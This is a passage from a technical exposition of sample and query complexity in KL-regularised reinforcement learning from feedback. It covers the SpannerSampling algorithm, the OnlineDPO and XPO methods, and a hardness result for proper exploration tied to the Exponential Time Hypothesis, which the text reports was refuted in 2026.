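The algorithm has two phases. In the first, the learner draws a huge number of responses and gets scores for a small, varied subset. In the second, it fits a reward model to the scores and improves the fit by drawing and scoring responses that the reward model rates highly.

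### Phase one: scoring only what is new

Realizability makes reward differences linear in feature differences, so the algorithm works with pairs of responses. For two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, let v = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′). The scored pairs form the spanner. A d × d matrix Σ records how much the learner has measured in each direction. It starts as λ times the identity matrix, with λ = (R_max/B)², where B is the greatest length that θ may have. Each scored pair adds vvᵀ to it. The novelty of a new pair is

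u(v) = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

If every scored difference has length 1 and lies along a coordinate axis, a new pair along an axis that already has n scored pairs has u² = 1/(λ + n), so its novelty falls as n grows.

Phase one repeats the following steps for T_prompt prompts:

1. Draw pairs of responses from the base model, up to a limit of T_span pairs.
2. If a pair has novelty above a threshold ν, submit both responses to the judge, add the pair to the spanner, update Σ and go to the next prompt.
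3. If no pair passes the threshold, go to the next prompt without asking for any scores.

On the hard problems from the lower bound, two null responses have identical features, so their difference has zero novelty. The learner therefore requests no scores until a pair contains the good response.

The threshold is ν = β/(R_max√d), up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. With d = 10, β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, ν² is 0.001, so a pair along one axis counts as new until the learner has scored about 1,000 pairs like it. By then, the error in a predicted reward difference along that axis is about β, the accuracy phase two requires. Covering all ten axes takes about 10,000 pairs.

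### Why the spanner stays small

Real feature differences don't line up with axes, so the general proof, called an elliptic-potential argument, uses the determinant of Σ. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + u(v)², which is at least 1 + ν² because the learner adds only pairs with u(v) > ν.

The determinant can't keep growing at that rate. Features have length at most 1, so v has length at most 2, and each pair adds at most 4 to the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ. For a given sum, the determinant is largest when all directions have equal weight. After k pairs it is at most (λ + 4k/d)^d. Comparing the two bounds gives

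k · log(1 + ν²) ≤ d · log(1 + 4k/(dλ)).

The left side grows in proportion to k and the right side only logarithmically, so k can't exceed d/ν² by more than a logarithmic factor. With d = 10, ν² = 0.001 and λ = 1, the inequality allows about 107,000 scored pairs, roughly ten times d/ν², which is 10,000. This limit stays the same however many pairs the learner draws, because the number drawn doesn't appear in the inequality.

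### How coverage enters

The spanner also has to cover the directions that matter for the best policy π*, which takes more samples when coverage is poor.

If the learner draws T_span pairs for a prompt and finds nothing new, the chance that a fresh pair from the base model is new is probably at most about 1/T_span. Coverage limits how much more often π* produces any given response than the base model does, so replacing one response in the pair with a response from π* raises this chance by a factor of at most C_cov, to at most about C_cov/T_span. To make this bound small, the learner must draw many more than C_cov pairs.

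Each prompt that yields a new pair adds to the spanner, whose size has a limit. If the spanner holds at most 10,000 pairs and the learner goes through a million prompts, at most 1% of the prompts yield a new pair. Pairs only become less novel as Σ grows, so at the end of the phase the probability that a random prompt yields a new pair is likely about 1% or less.

The word "spanner" usually has a stricter meaning. A classical spanner is a set of d vectors such that every vector in a larger collection is a combination of them with bounded coefficients. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) uses a relaxed version that allows a small error in each combination, but it must still account for every vector. A learner that can only sample cannot realistically do this, because a response with probability 10⁻¹² may point in a direction that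 no other response does. Foster and colleagues therefore aim to cover only most of what π* would produce.

### Phase two: fitting rewards and drawing responses

The second phase runs for T_exp rounds. In each round the learner

1. fits θ by least squares, so that predicted reward differences match the observed score differences on all pairs scored so far;
2. receives a prompt and draws a comparison response y′ from the base model;
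3. sets the predicted reward of any response y, relative to y′, to ⟨θ, v⟩ if u(v) ≤ ν and to zero otherwise;
4. draws a response y with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the exponential of this predicted reward over β;
5. has both responses scored and adds the pair to the data.

Setting uncertain predictions to zero is called truncation. It uses the matrix Σ from the end of phase one, which stays fixed afterward. Many exploration methods add a bonus to the predicted reward of uncertain responses. Phase two adds no such bonus, because phase one has already searched for new directions.

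Step 4 uses rejection sampling to draw from the new policy, which the learner can't sample directly. Let w(y) be the ratio of the new policy's probability of y to the base model's, and let M be a number at least as large as any w(y). The learner draws y from the base model and keeps it with probability w(y)/M. The chance of drawing and keeping a particular y is π_ref(y|x) · w(y)/M, which is the new policy's probability of y divided by M. The responses the learner keeps therefore follow the new policy exactly, and it takes M draws on average to keep one.

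Calculating w(y) requires a normalising constant Z, the average of the exponential term over the base model's responses. The algorithm estimates Z from a separate batch of draws, and with high probability the estimate is between a quarter and twice the true value. An error of this size changes how often the learner keeps a response but not the distribution of kept responses, as long as M is at least four times the largest ratio. If the learner keeps nothing within a set number of draws, it returns an ordinary response from the base model.

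### What goes wrong without truncation

A wrong θ can define a policy with far worse coverage than the best policy, and rejection sampling then becomes hopeless.

For example, let β = 0.1 and suppose one prompt has three possible responses. The null response has zero features and reward 0. The good response has base probability 0.00095 and reward 1, and its features point along the first axis. The third response has base probability 10⁻⁷ and reward 0, and its features point along the second axis. The true weights are θ* = (1, 0), and the coverage coefficient is about 1,000.

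The learner will probably never see the third response, so its data contain nothing about the second weight. Any value of that weight fits the data equally well, so least squares might return θ = (1, 2). These weights predict a reward of 2 for the third response, and the resulting policy would choose it 69% of the time, 6.9 million times as often as the base model does. Rejection sampling from this policy would take millions of draws per accepted response, and most of the accepted responses would be worthless.

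With truncation, the third response counts as uncertain and has a predicted reward of zero relative to the null response. It stays extremely rare, and the largest ratio returns to about 1,000.

The general argument relies on the choice of ν. Least squares guarantees, with high probability, that the error in θ has a limited size when measured through Σ. Multiplying that limit by the largest novelty allowed, ν, bounds the error in any predicted reward difference that survives truncation, and ν is just small enough to make this bound equal to β. The exponent is then wrong by at most 1, so each response's weight is wrong by a factor of at most e. A similar error can affect the normalising constant, which may also lose up to half its value through truncation, provided that π* puts at least half its probability on responses that aren't uncertain. Together these factors give

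largest ratio under the truncated policy ≤ 2e² · C_cov,

or about 15 times C_cov, for most prompts and comparison responses. The factor of four for the error in Z then leads to the threshold M = 8e² · C_cov, about 59 times C_cov.

### From prediction errors to lost reward

Foster and colleagues next bound how far a truncated policy falls short of the best one. Let e be the error in a predicted reward difference, counted as zero for pairs that truncation removes. Fix a small probability q, and call a prompt settled if two responses from the base model form an uncertain pair with probability at most q. Then

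shortfall ≤ (1/β) · E[e²] + 18 · R_max · C_cov · q + 2 · R_max · P(prompt not settled),

where E[e²] is the average squared error over pairs from the truncated policy. The middle term covers uncertain responses on settled prompts, and the last term allows for the worst on all other prompts. Phase one controls both of them, and phase two reduces the first.

The first term contains the square of the error because the penalty for leaving the base model smooths the objective. For a policy fitted to slightly wrong rewards, the shortfall is

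β · log E[exp(−e/β)] + E[e].

When |e| ≤ β, exp(−e/β) is at most 1 − e/β + e²/β². Since log(1 + a) ≤ a, the logarithm contributes at most −E[e] + E[e²]/β, and the terms in E[e] cancel, leaving a bound of E[e²]/β. With β = 0.1, a prediction error of 0.01 lowers regularised reward by at most 0.001.

The elliptic-potential argument also bounds the total squared error over phase two. Each round either draws a pair in a direction that the data already cover, where the prediction is accurate, or adds information about a direction where it was poor. The average squared error over T_exp rounds is therefore about d²R_max²/T_exp, without logarithms. Dividing by β and setting the result equal to the target error ε gives

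T_exp = d²R_max²/(βε).

Methods that don't use the smoothing typically need a number of scores proportional to 1/ε². XPO is one of them, with a guarantee of d²/ε². With d = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is a million scores, compared with 100,000 for SpannerSampling.

### The guarantee and a worked example

Theorem 3.1 combines these pieces. Leaving out the dependence on the allowed failure probability, SpannerSampling comes within ε of the best KL-regularised reward with

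T_data = Õ(R_max²/β) · d²/min{ε, β}

T_comp = Õ(C_cov · R_max²/β²) · T_data²,

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. The algorithm returns one of the policies from phase two, picked at random, and the error bound applies to the average over that pick. The minimum in the first formula reflects the two phases. The spanner needs about d²R_max²/β² scores whatever the target error, and phase two needs d²R_max²/(βε).

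For d = 10, β = ε = 0.1, R_max = 1 and C_cov = 1,000, the sampling requirements are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward queries | d²R_max²/(β · min{ε, β}) | 10⁴ |
| Rounds in phase two, T_exp | d²R_max²/(βε) | 10⁴ |
| Prompts in phase one, T_prompt | (R_max²/β²) · T_exp | 10⁶ |
| Pairs per prompt, T_span | C_cov · T_exp | 10⁷ |
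| Sampling calls in phase one | T_prompt · T_span | 10¹³ |
| Sampling calls in phase two | C_cov · T_exp | 10⁷ |

Nearly all the sampling happens in phase one, on prompts that produce no scores. The learner has no test for whether it has found every important direction, so it goes through all ten million pairs for each of these prompts. An easy problem therefore takes almost as many samples as a hard one with the same settings. At 1,000 tokens per response, 10¹³ calls produce 10¹⁶ tokens.

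The lower bound is far below this, on the order of 148 calls at β = 0.1 for an error of 1/4. If C_cov doubles and everything else stays the same, the algorithm's calls double, and so does the lower bound until it reaches the limit set by β. The algorithm's calls also grow with the fourth power of the dimension and, for ε below β, with 1/ε², while the lower bound for the weak oracle depends on neither. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce these factors.

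Their own proof already allows some reduction. It bounds the error for any choice of the three settings by

(R_max²/β) · (d²/T_exp + d²R_max²/(β²T_prompt) + C_cov/T_span),

without logarithms. In the example, 10⁵ pairs per prompt are enough to bring the last term down to 0.1, so the choice of 10⁷ is larger than necessary by a factor of d². The smaller setting reduces the total to 10¹¹ sampling calls and leaves the number of scores unchanged. The middle term is harder to reduce. It requires a million prompts, because errors on prompts that aren't settled count about R_max/β times over in the full proof.

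The example also doesn't show the algorithm saving any scores. OnlineDPO, which scores every response it draws, has a lower bound of order min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} reward queries on some problems. With C_cov = 1,000, that is about 1,000 scores, fewer than SpannerSampling's 10,000. The saving appears when coverage is much worse. With β = ε = 0.05 and C_cov = 10⁸, SpannerSampling needs about 40,000 scores, while OnlineDPO may need a hundred million. But the formula for sampling calls then gives 6 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to run. In practice, the theorem establishes that a learner can avoid needing more scores when coverage is poor, but the number of samples remains very high.

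### What the learner must have

The guarantee depends on linear features that satisfy realizability. The features must also be quick to read, because the learner calculates the novelty of every pair it draws. Apart from sampling, the algorithm needs little computation to solve least squares, invert a d × d matrix and take inner products.

The learner also needs an upper bound on C_cov, which sets both the rejection threshold M and the number of pairs per prompt. If its guess is too low, phase one may stop before it finds an important direction, and the rejection sampler will produce the rarest good responses less often than it should. If the guess is too high, the learner makes proportionally more calls than it needs. The bound C_cov ≤ exp(R_max/β) is always safe, but in the example it is 22,026, which would multiply the number of calls by 22.

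Using the final policy also takes many draws from the base model. The algorithm produces a reward model and a sampling procedure, rather than a network that writes good responses directly, and the procedure needs Õ(C_cov) draws for every response. The factors hidden by the Õ notation are large. In the example, where M is about 59,000, the sampler makes about 2.5 million draws to estimate Z and then about 59,000 more on average before it keeps a response, so each response takes more than 2,500 × C_cov draws.

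A developer might prefer to do this computation once, by generating many responses and training a model to imitate them. Foster and colleagues do something similar in another proof, where they use imitation learning to convert the output into a linear softmax policy. That alone doesn't make sampling efficient, since the policy is defined over whole responses and may have no token-by-token form that a language model could sample from directly. Training an ordinary network on the responses would make sampling efficient, but the theorem gives no guarantee for that network.

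If the judge only picks the better of two responses instead of giving numerical scores, the learner can replace least squares with a logistic fit. The guarantee stays the same except that the number of judgements increases by a factor of exp(R_max). This factor is about 2.7 when R_max = 1 and about 22,026 when R_max = 10.

### Beyond linear features

For other kinds of reward model, the algorithm needs a different measure of novelty. A natural candidate considers all reward functions that the learner thinks possible. A pair is new if two of these functions roughly agree on the pairs scored so far but disagree on this one. Formally, its novelty is the largest value, over two candidate functions, of

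disagreement on the new pair / √(λ + sum of squared disagreements on the scored pairs).

For linear functions this is roughly u(v). The eluder dimension is the largest total squared novelty that any sequence of pairs can accumulate, with each term capped at 1. It takes the place of d in the elliptic-potential argument. Foster and colleagues expect their results to extend fairly easily to classes with a small eluder dimension. They are less sure about realistic classes such as transformers, whose eluder dimension may be very large. Finding the two functions that disagree most can also be computationally hard. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* avoids both problems by applying the linear novelty score to a real model's hidden states, but it has no guarantee of this kind.

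Two later papers cover general reward classes by dropping the measure of novelty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a learner that gets preferences between pairs of responses. In every round, it draws one response from its current policy and one from the base model, gets a judgement of which is better, and refits. It adds no bonus for uncertainty. The method works because, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, coverage is at most exp(1/β) for every possible optimal policy. Each such policy also makes every response at least exp(−1/β) times as likely as the base model does. Data from the base model therefore contain some information about every candidate policy.

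The cost of relying on this is exponential in 1/β. With N candidate preference functions, the total shortfall over T rounds is at most of order

exp(1/β) · (eluder dimension) · log(N·T),

again leaving out the failure probability.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension. Their simplest algorithm receives a numerical reward for one response per round, fits a reward function by least squares, and samples from the policy which that function defines. They first bound each round's shortfall by 1/β times the average squared prediction error under a policy close to the current one. Any two policies of this form have a bounded likelihood ratio, so data from all the earlier rounds limit the error under the current policy. After t rounds the squared error is at most about exp(2/β)/t. Adding this up over T rounds gives a total shortfall of order

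(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(N·T).

Wang and colleagues also extend the result to preferences.

We can compare these bounds with SpannerSampling using a linear class with d = 10, for which log N and the eluder dimension are both about 10, and a target average error of ε = 0.1. The average error is the total shortfall divided by the number of rounds, so setting it equal to ε gives the number of judgements needed, ignoring constants and remaining logarithms.

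| Method | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SpannerSampling | 1,000 | 10⁴ |
| Wu and colleagues | 2,700 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Wang and colleagues | 740 | 5 × 10¹¹ |

These are upper bounds, and the middle row counts preferences instead of numerical scores, so the ranking at β = 1 means little. At β = 0.1 the gaps are large enough to matter despite these caveats. Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own comparison with bonus-based methods, where the better guarantee shifts from greedy sampling to explicit exploration as the penalty weakens. The lower bound for OnlineDPO, which also samples from its fitted policy and scores everything, suggests that some exponential growth is unavoidable for methods of this type.

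Both papers treat drawing a response from the fitted policy as a single step. A learner with only the base model could do this by rejection sampling, which would take up to about exp(1/β) draws per response, or 22,026 at β = 0.1. It wouldn't need to know C_cov, because the bound on the likelihood ratio holds for every policy in the class. However, it would submit every response it kept for judging. No published guarantee yet combines SpannerSampling's small number of scores with a reward class as rich as a transformer.

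## Hardness of building exploration into the training objective

SpannerSampling explores by drawing many responses and choosing which to submit for scores. Developers usually use a simpler method. They train the model on the scores collected so far, have the updated model write new responses, and send those to the judge. To add exploration, they can change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. A suitable objective keeps the number of reward queries small even when good responses are very rare. But such an objective is hard to minimise, and Foster and colleagues connect this difficulty to a hard problem in logic.

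### Reward queries in OnlineDPO and XPO

OnlineDPO builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy without a separate reward model. Every policy π implies a reward difference between two responses to the same prompt:

implied difference = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)).

For the best policy π*, the implied difference equals the true one. In each round, OnlineDPO fits the implied differences to the observed differences in score before it draws its next pair.

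This procedure doesn't favour responses that the learner hasn't tried. Suppose β = 0.05 and a prompt has two possible responses, a good one with base probability 10⁻⁶ and reward 1, and a null response with reward 0. Almost every pair consists of two null responses, whose implied difference is zero under any policy, so fitting these pairs doesn't move the learner away from the base model. If it stays there, the good response takes 500,000 rounds to appear on average, which requires scoring a million responses.

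Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this failure in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a two-response problem on which OnlineDPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 short of the best KL-regularised reward for the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is six rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The lower bound of order min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} on OnlineDPO's reward queries comes from this failure. Foster and colleagues add that OnlineDPO needs at most polynomially many queries in C_cov, d and 1/ε, so it works well when coverage is good.

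XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, makes two changes. It draws one response of each pair from the current policy and the other from the base model. It also adds a bonus to the objective:

α · (sum of log π(ỹ|x) over all base-model responses ỹ drawn so far),

where α > 0 sets the strength of exploration. Because training minimises the objective, the bonus lowers the probability of responses that the base model already produces, and that probability has to go somewhere else.

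Reward differences that the data have already settled limit where it can go. If f is the reward function that a policy implies, then

β log π(ỹ|x) = f(ỹ) − V_f + β log π_ref(ỹ|x),

where V_f = β log(average of exp(f/β) over the base model's responses). V_f is the highest KL-regularised reward available if f is correct. The last term doesn't depend on π, so the bonus favours reward functions with a large V_f compared with f(ỹ). Among the reward functions that fit the data about equally well, XPO therefore picks one that promises a lot more than the base model delivers. This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, a standard principle in reinforcement learning. If the promise is true, the learner earns a high reward. If it is false, the next scores show where the reward function was wrong.

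In the example with two responses, each response has a single feature, which is 0 for the null response and 1 for the rare, good response, and θ lies between −1 and 1. After one round of null responses, every θ fits the scores equally well, and the bonus is smallest at θ = 1. The policy for θ = 1 gives the good response 99.8% of the time, so XPO very probably tries it in the second round. If that response had been worthless, a score of 0 would have moved θ back towards zero, provided α was small.

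Exploration also depends on where the comparison response comes from. According to Xie and colleagues, a learner that draws both responses from its current policy can fail to explore adequately when β is small, even if the base model has good coverage.

For a finite class of policies Π, XPO needs about C · log|Π|/ε² preference judgements, where C is the coverability, a different quantity from the coverage coefficient. Coverability is the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all policies in the class, with the sampling distribution μ chosen to make that largest ratio as small as possible. With two responses, a uniform μ keeps the ratio at 2 or below, regardless of the base model. Foster and colleagues adapt the result to linear softmax policies and numerical scores, which gives the figure of about d²/ε² reward queries. With preferences, the number also grows exponentially with R_max.

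### Why the bonus is hard to optimise

XPO found the rare response so quickly in the example because its objective already contained information about that response. For a linear softmax policy,

log π_θ(ỹ|x) = log π_ref(ỹ|x) + ⟨θ, φ(x,ỹ)⟩/β − log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β).

The sum runs over every possible response, including those the learner has never drawn. For long responses, it has far too many terms to add up.

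Even if a learner could calculate the sum, the objective would be hard to minimise because of its shape. The least-squares fit is convex in θ, meaning it curves upward and has no false minima to trap a descending search. The log of a sum of exponentials is also convex, but it appears in the bonus with a minus sign, so the bonus is concave and curves downward. Minimising a concave function over a cube requires comparing the corners, and a cube in 300 dimensions has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. The full objective adds a convex part to a concave part, so in general it is neither convex nor concave.

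A smaller β makes this worse. In the example, each null response drawn from the base model adds a downward curvature of α · p(1 − p)/β² to the bonus, where p is the probability of the good response under π_θ. At β = 1, p never exceeds about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the curvature is at most about 0.000003α. At β = 0.05, p passes one half as θ grows, and the curvature reaches 100α. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to become harder as β approaches zero. They also note that the objective becomes convex once β is about as large as R_max, where the penalty leaves little reason to explore.

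A non-convex problem isn't necessarily hard. Developers routinely train neural networks on non-convex objectives, and they can run gradient descent on XPO's objective because it is differentiable. In a proof-of-concept experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched versions of DPO without an exploration bonus while using significantly less preference data. However, their theorem assumes the learner finds the exact minimum in every round, and they left open whether any efficient algorithm can do that.

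### Theorem 4.1 and proper exploration

Foster and colleagues answer this question for a much wider group of methods. They call a learner proper if every response it submits for a score is a fresh draw from some policy π_θ in its class. The learner may choose θ in any way, using all earlier responses and scores. Methods that pick their next policy by minimising a loss over the class, such as OnlineDPO and XPO, are therefore proper, whatever the loss.

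SpannerSampling is improper for two reasons. Its first phase draws from the base model, which belongs to the class, but submits only the pairs that look new, which changes the distribution of scored responses. Its second phase draws from truncated policies outside the class.

Theorem 4.1 assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that no randomised algorithm solves 3SAT with n clauses in time 2^o(n), meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Under this assumption, no proper learner can meet both of these limits on every problem with linear softmax policies and R_max = 1:

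- The number of reward queries is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability.
- The running time and the number of sampling calls are polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

The limit on running time is loose enough for a learner to keep sampling until it draws the rarest response that matters, because C_cov is at most exp(1/β) when R_max = 1. SpannerSampling meets both limits. OnlineDPO exceeds the limit on reward queries. XPO meets that limit, so under the assumption it must exceed the limit on running time.

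The result holds with a single prompt and even with the strong oracle, which samples from any π_θ in one call. It also holds if the oracle reveals each response's log-probability, which would make the hard problems used in Theorem 2.1, the lower bound on sampling calls, much easier. The learner's final policy can be outside the class, because the restriction applies only to the policies the learner uses to explore.

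### Clauses as responses

The proof is a reduction. Foster and colleagues show how to use a fast proper learner to solve a logic problem that should have no fast solution.

The logic problem is Max-k-DNF. It has d variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause lists k variables with a required value for each, and an assignment satisfies the clause only if all k values match. The task is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. With k = 3, one clause might require the first variable to be true, the second false and the third true, and a random assignment would satisfy it one time in eight.

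Foster and colleagues turn such a formula into an exploration problem as follows:

- Each clause becomes a response, and there is also a null response.
- The base model gives the null response with probability 1 − exp(−1/β) and divides the rest equally among the clauses.
- The weights θ form a list of d numbers between −1 and 1. A list containing only 1s and −1s is an assignment, with 1 for true and −1 for false.
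- A clause's feature vector has 1/k for each variable that must be true, −1/k for each that must be false, and zeros elsewhere. The null response has only zeros.
- The true weights θ* are an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, and the reward of a response is ⟨θ*, φ(y)⟩.

The three-part clause above has features 1/3, −1/3 and 1/3. If θ* satisfies it, its reward is 1. If θ* gets one variable wrong, the reward is 1/3. (Foster and colleagues later shift and rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.)

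The base probability cancels the exponential factor exactly when an assignment satisfies a clause. Such a clause starts with probability exp(−1/β)/m and gains a factor of exp(1/β), so its weight is 1/m. Any other clause has a weight of at most exp(−1/(βk))/m, which is negligible when β is small. The null response keeps a weight of almost 1. The chance that π_θ produces a clause is therefore close to the share of clauses that θ satisfies, as long as that share is small. With k = 20 and β = 0.0025, the numbers are:

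| Choice of θ | Chance that π_θ produces a clause |
|---|---|
| Assignment that satisfies 10% of the clauses | 0.09 |
| Assignment that satisfies 1% of the clauses | 0.01 |
| Assignment that satisfies one clause in a million, as a random guess does on average | 10⁻⁶ |
| θ = 0, the base model | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |

A proper learner gets useful scores only when it submits clauses, so to get them often it needs a policy that often produces clauses. Finding such a policy amounts to finding a good assignment.

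This problem arises in XPO's first update. After a round of null responses, minimising the bonus means maximising the sum of exp(⟨θ, φ(i)⟩/β) over all clauses i. This function is convex, so its maximum is at a corner of the cube, which is an assignment. For small β, each satisfied clause contributes exp(1/β) and the others contribute almost nothing in comparison, so the update is practically the same as solving Max-k-DNF.

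### A judge that always answers zero

To solve logic problems with a proper learner, a solver has to answer the learner's requests for samples and rewards. Samples are easy to supply because the solver has the whole formula, so it can calculate the probability of every response under any π_θ and draw from that distribution. Rewards are harder because they depend on θ*, the assignment the solver is trying to find.

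Foster and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring every submitted response as zero. Zero is the correct score for the null response, so the simulation goes wrong only when the learner submits a clause. Let T be the number of reward queries and s the share of clauses that the best assignment satisfies. The argument splits into two cases.

In one case, the learner's exploration policies produce clauses with probability at most 1/(4T) in each round, so the probability that any score is wrong over T queries is at most 1/4. The learner therefore usually behaves as it would with the true judge and returns a nearly optimal policy. The best policy produces clauses with probability at least s/2, and Foster and colleagues choose the target error so that a nearly optimal policy must do so with probability at least s/4. The signs of the returned policy's weights then give an assignment that satisfies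 at least s/16 of the clauses.

In the other case, some exploration policy produces clauses with probability above 1/(4T). The simulated scores may then be wrong, but this doesn't matter because the signs of that policy's weights already satisfy more than s/(16T) of the clauses.

Either way, the solver finds a fairly good assignment by checking the θ from every round and the final θ. This step relies on proper exploration because a policy outside the class might have no θ to read an assignment from. If the learner's final policy is outside the class, Foster and colleagues first sample responses from it and fit a linear softmax policy to them, which takes no reward queries.

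An improper learner could handle the same exploration problem with a real judge. It would draw from the base model until a clause appeared, which takes about exp(1/β) calls, and submit that clause. The scores of d clauses with linearly independent features would reveal θ*. A proper learner can draw the same clauses, but it must submit a fresh draw rather than a response it has already seen, and the fresh draw is almost certainly null.

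The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a method that trains the model in the usual way, draws a thousand responses and has the judge score only the most unusual ones. Foster and colleagues also leave open whether training could produce other kinds of policy that explore efficiently, for example through a different form of regularisation.

### Making the logic problem hard enough

The solver distinguishes formulas in which some assignment satisfies a share s of the clauses from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a share s/(16T). To get a contradiction, Foster and colleagues need this task to be hard even when T is a large power of d.

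The proof starts from a theorem by Siu On Chan, which concerns constraints that each involve a fixed number of variables. The theorem shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether an assignment can satisfy nearly all the constraints or only a small share. The proof replaces each constraint with a few clauses, one for each way of satisfying it. It then widens the gap between the two cases by joining every sequence of t clauses into one clause that requires all of them. At t = 3, if the best assignment satisfied 10% of the original clauses, it satisfies 0.1% of the new ones, and if it satisfied 0.1%, it now satisfies one in a billion. The ratio between the two cases grows from a hundred to a million.

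Repetition makes the formula much larger, turning m clauses into mᵗ, and the proof requires t to grow like log d. The clause length k must grow at the same rate, because a learner that submits more than about 2ᵏ responses could expect to hit a clause by guessing assignments at random. With s = 1/d, the proof sets β = 1/(k² log(16d)), so 1/β is of order log³ d.

These settings are far from any real training run. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, which is smaller than the proof requires, β is about 0.001 and exp(1/β) is about 10⁴²⁰. The theorem allows a proper learner a running time polynomial in that number, and SpannerSampling would need at least that many sampling calls to guarantee success. Theorem 4.1 compares how fast computational requirements grow on worst-case problems, so it doesn't imply that XPO fails at the sizes and values of β that developers use.

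### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3SAT algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic, which appeared in October 2026, refuted the assumption behind Theorem 4.1. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), omitting the log log n factor in Brunner and colleagues' bound.

The improvement over exponential time is small. For a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so the exponent falls from a million to about 270,000, ignoring constants and the log log n factor. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that it establishes a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

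Foster and colleagues assumed the randomised form of the hypothesis, which also covers algorithms that make random choices. This form is also false, because OpenAI's algorithm is deterministic, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, and deterministic algorithms are a special case of randomised ones. Theorem 4.1 remains correct as a conditional statement, but because its assumption is false, it no longer gives any reason to think that proper learners are slow.

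The refutation doesn't provide a fast proper learner either, because the reduction turns a learner into a solver for logic problems and doesn't work in reverse. A developer could try to write XPO's optimisation as a 3SAT formula, but the new algorithm would still take nearly exponential time to solve it.

In The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Ramamohan Paturi, who co-proposed the hypothesis, said that existing work built around it won't disappear. There is a specific reason to think this is true of Theorem 4.1.

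### A weaker assumption that may be enough

Foster and colleagues use the hypothesis only near the end of their proof, and they need much less than it offers. Suppose that a proper learner did meet both limits in the theorem. Following their steps gives this algorithm for a 3SAT formula with n clauses:

1. Apply Chan's theorem to get a constraint problem whose size N is polynomial in n.
2. Convert the constraints to clauses and repeat them, which gives about N^O(log N) clauses with k of order log N.
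3. Run the learner on the resulting exploration problem and answer every reward query with zero. Its running time is polynomial in exp(1/β) and the number of clauses, which comes to 2^O(log³ N).
4. Check the assignments that the learner's weights give, and answer "satisfiable" if one of them satisfies enough clauses.

If the original formula is satisfiable, the algorithm outputs "satisfiable" with probability at least 1/4. It never gives that output for an unsatisfiable formula. Twenty independent runs would therefore all miss a satisfiable formula less than 1% of the time.

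Because N is polynomial in n, the total time is 2^O(log³ n). This running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the time of the new 3SAT algorithms. For n equal to a million, log³ n is about 2,600, compared with 270,000 for n/√log n.

On this reading, Theorem 4.1 holds with the same conclusion under the weaker assumption that no randomised algorithm solves 3SAT in quasi-polynomial time. This version is an inference from Foster and colleagues' proof, not a published result.

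The weaker assumption is unproved, and it is stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3SAT. A proof from P ≠ NP alone would need a different construction, because the repetition step and the small β both make the running time superpolynomial. The assumption still looks much safer than the one it replaces. Every problem in NP converts to 3SAT in polynomial time, so a quasi-polynomial algorithm for 3SAT would give one for all of them, and the October algorithms are much slower than that. But most researchers had also believed the hypothesis that has just failed, although Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, had doubted it for years.

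### Results that never relied on the hypothesis

The refutation doesn't affect Theorem 2.1, which allows the learner unlimited computation between requests. A learner that could solve 3SAT instantly would still need just as many sampling calls. The lower bound on OnlineDPO's reward queries still holds because the method can't learn from a response it hasn't drawn. The proof in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that finding a model's most likely response is NP-hard also remains valid, because NP-hardness doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

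A counting argument of this kind could not replace the assumption in Theorem 4.1, because a learner with unlimited computing power could solve those problems. It could draw from the base model until it had seen all m clauses, which takes about exp(1/β) · m · log m calls and stays within the theorem's limit. It could then minimise XPO's objective exactly in every round and succeed with about d²/ε² reward queries. This learner is proper, so the only obstacle is the time it takes to compute θ.

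## Costs when responses are built step by step

The sampling bounds so far count complete responses. But a language model writes one token at a time, so a learner can stop partway, judge the unfinished text and return to an earlier point. This can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial, if the learner can tell which unfinished responses are worth continuing.

In this section, a response consists of H steps. A step is usually one token, but can also be a sentence or a lemma in a proof. A prefix is the part of a response written so far. Each sampling call now returns one step, so a complete response takes H calls.

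### Token-level coverage

The token-level coverage coefficient C_cond is the largest value of

π*(next step | prompt, prefix) / π_ref(next step | prompt, prefix)

over all prompts, prefixes and next steps. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its H step ratios, so C_cov is at most C_cond^H.

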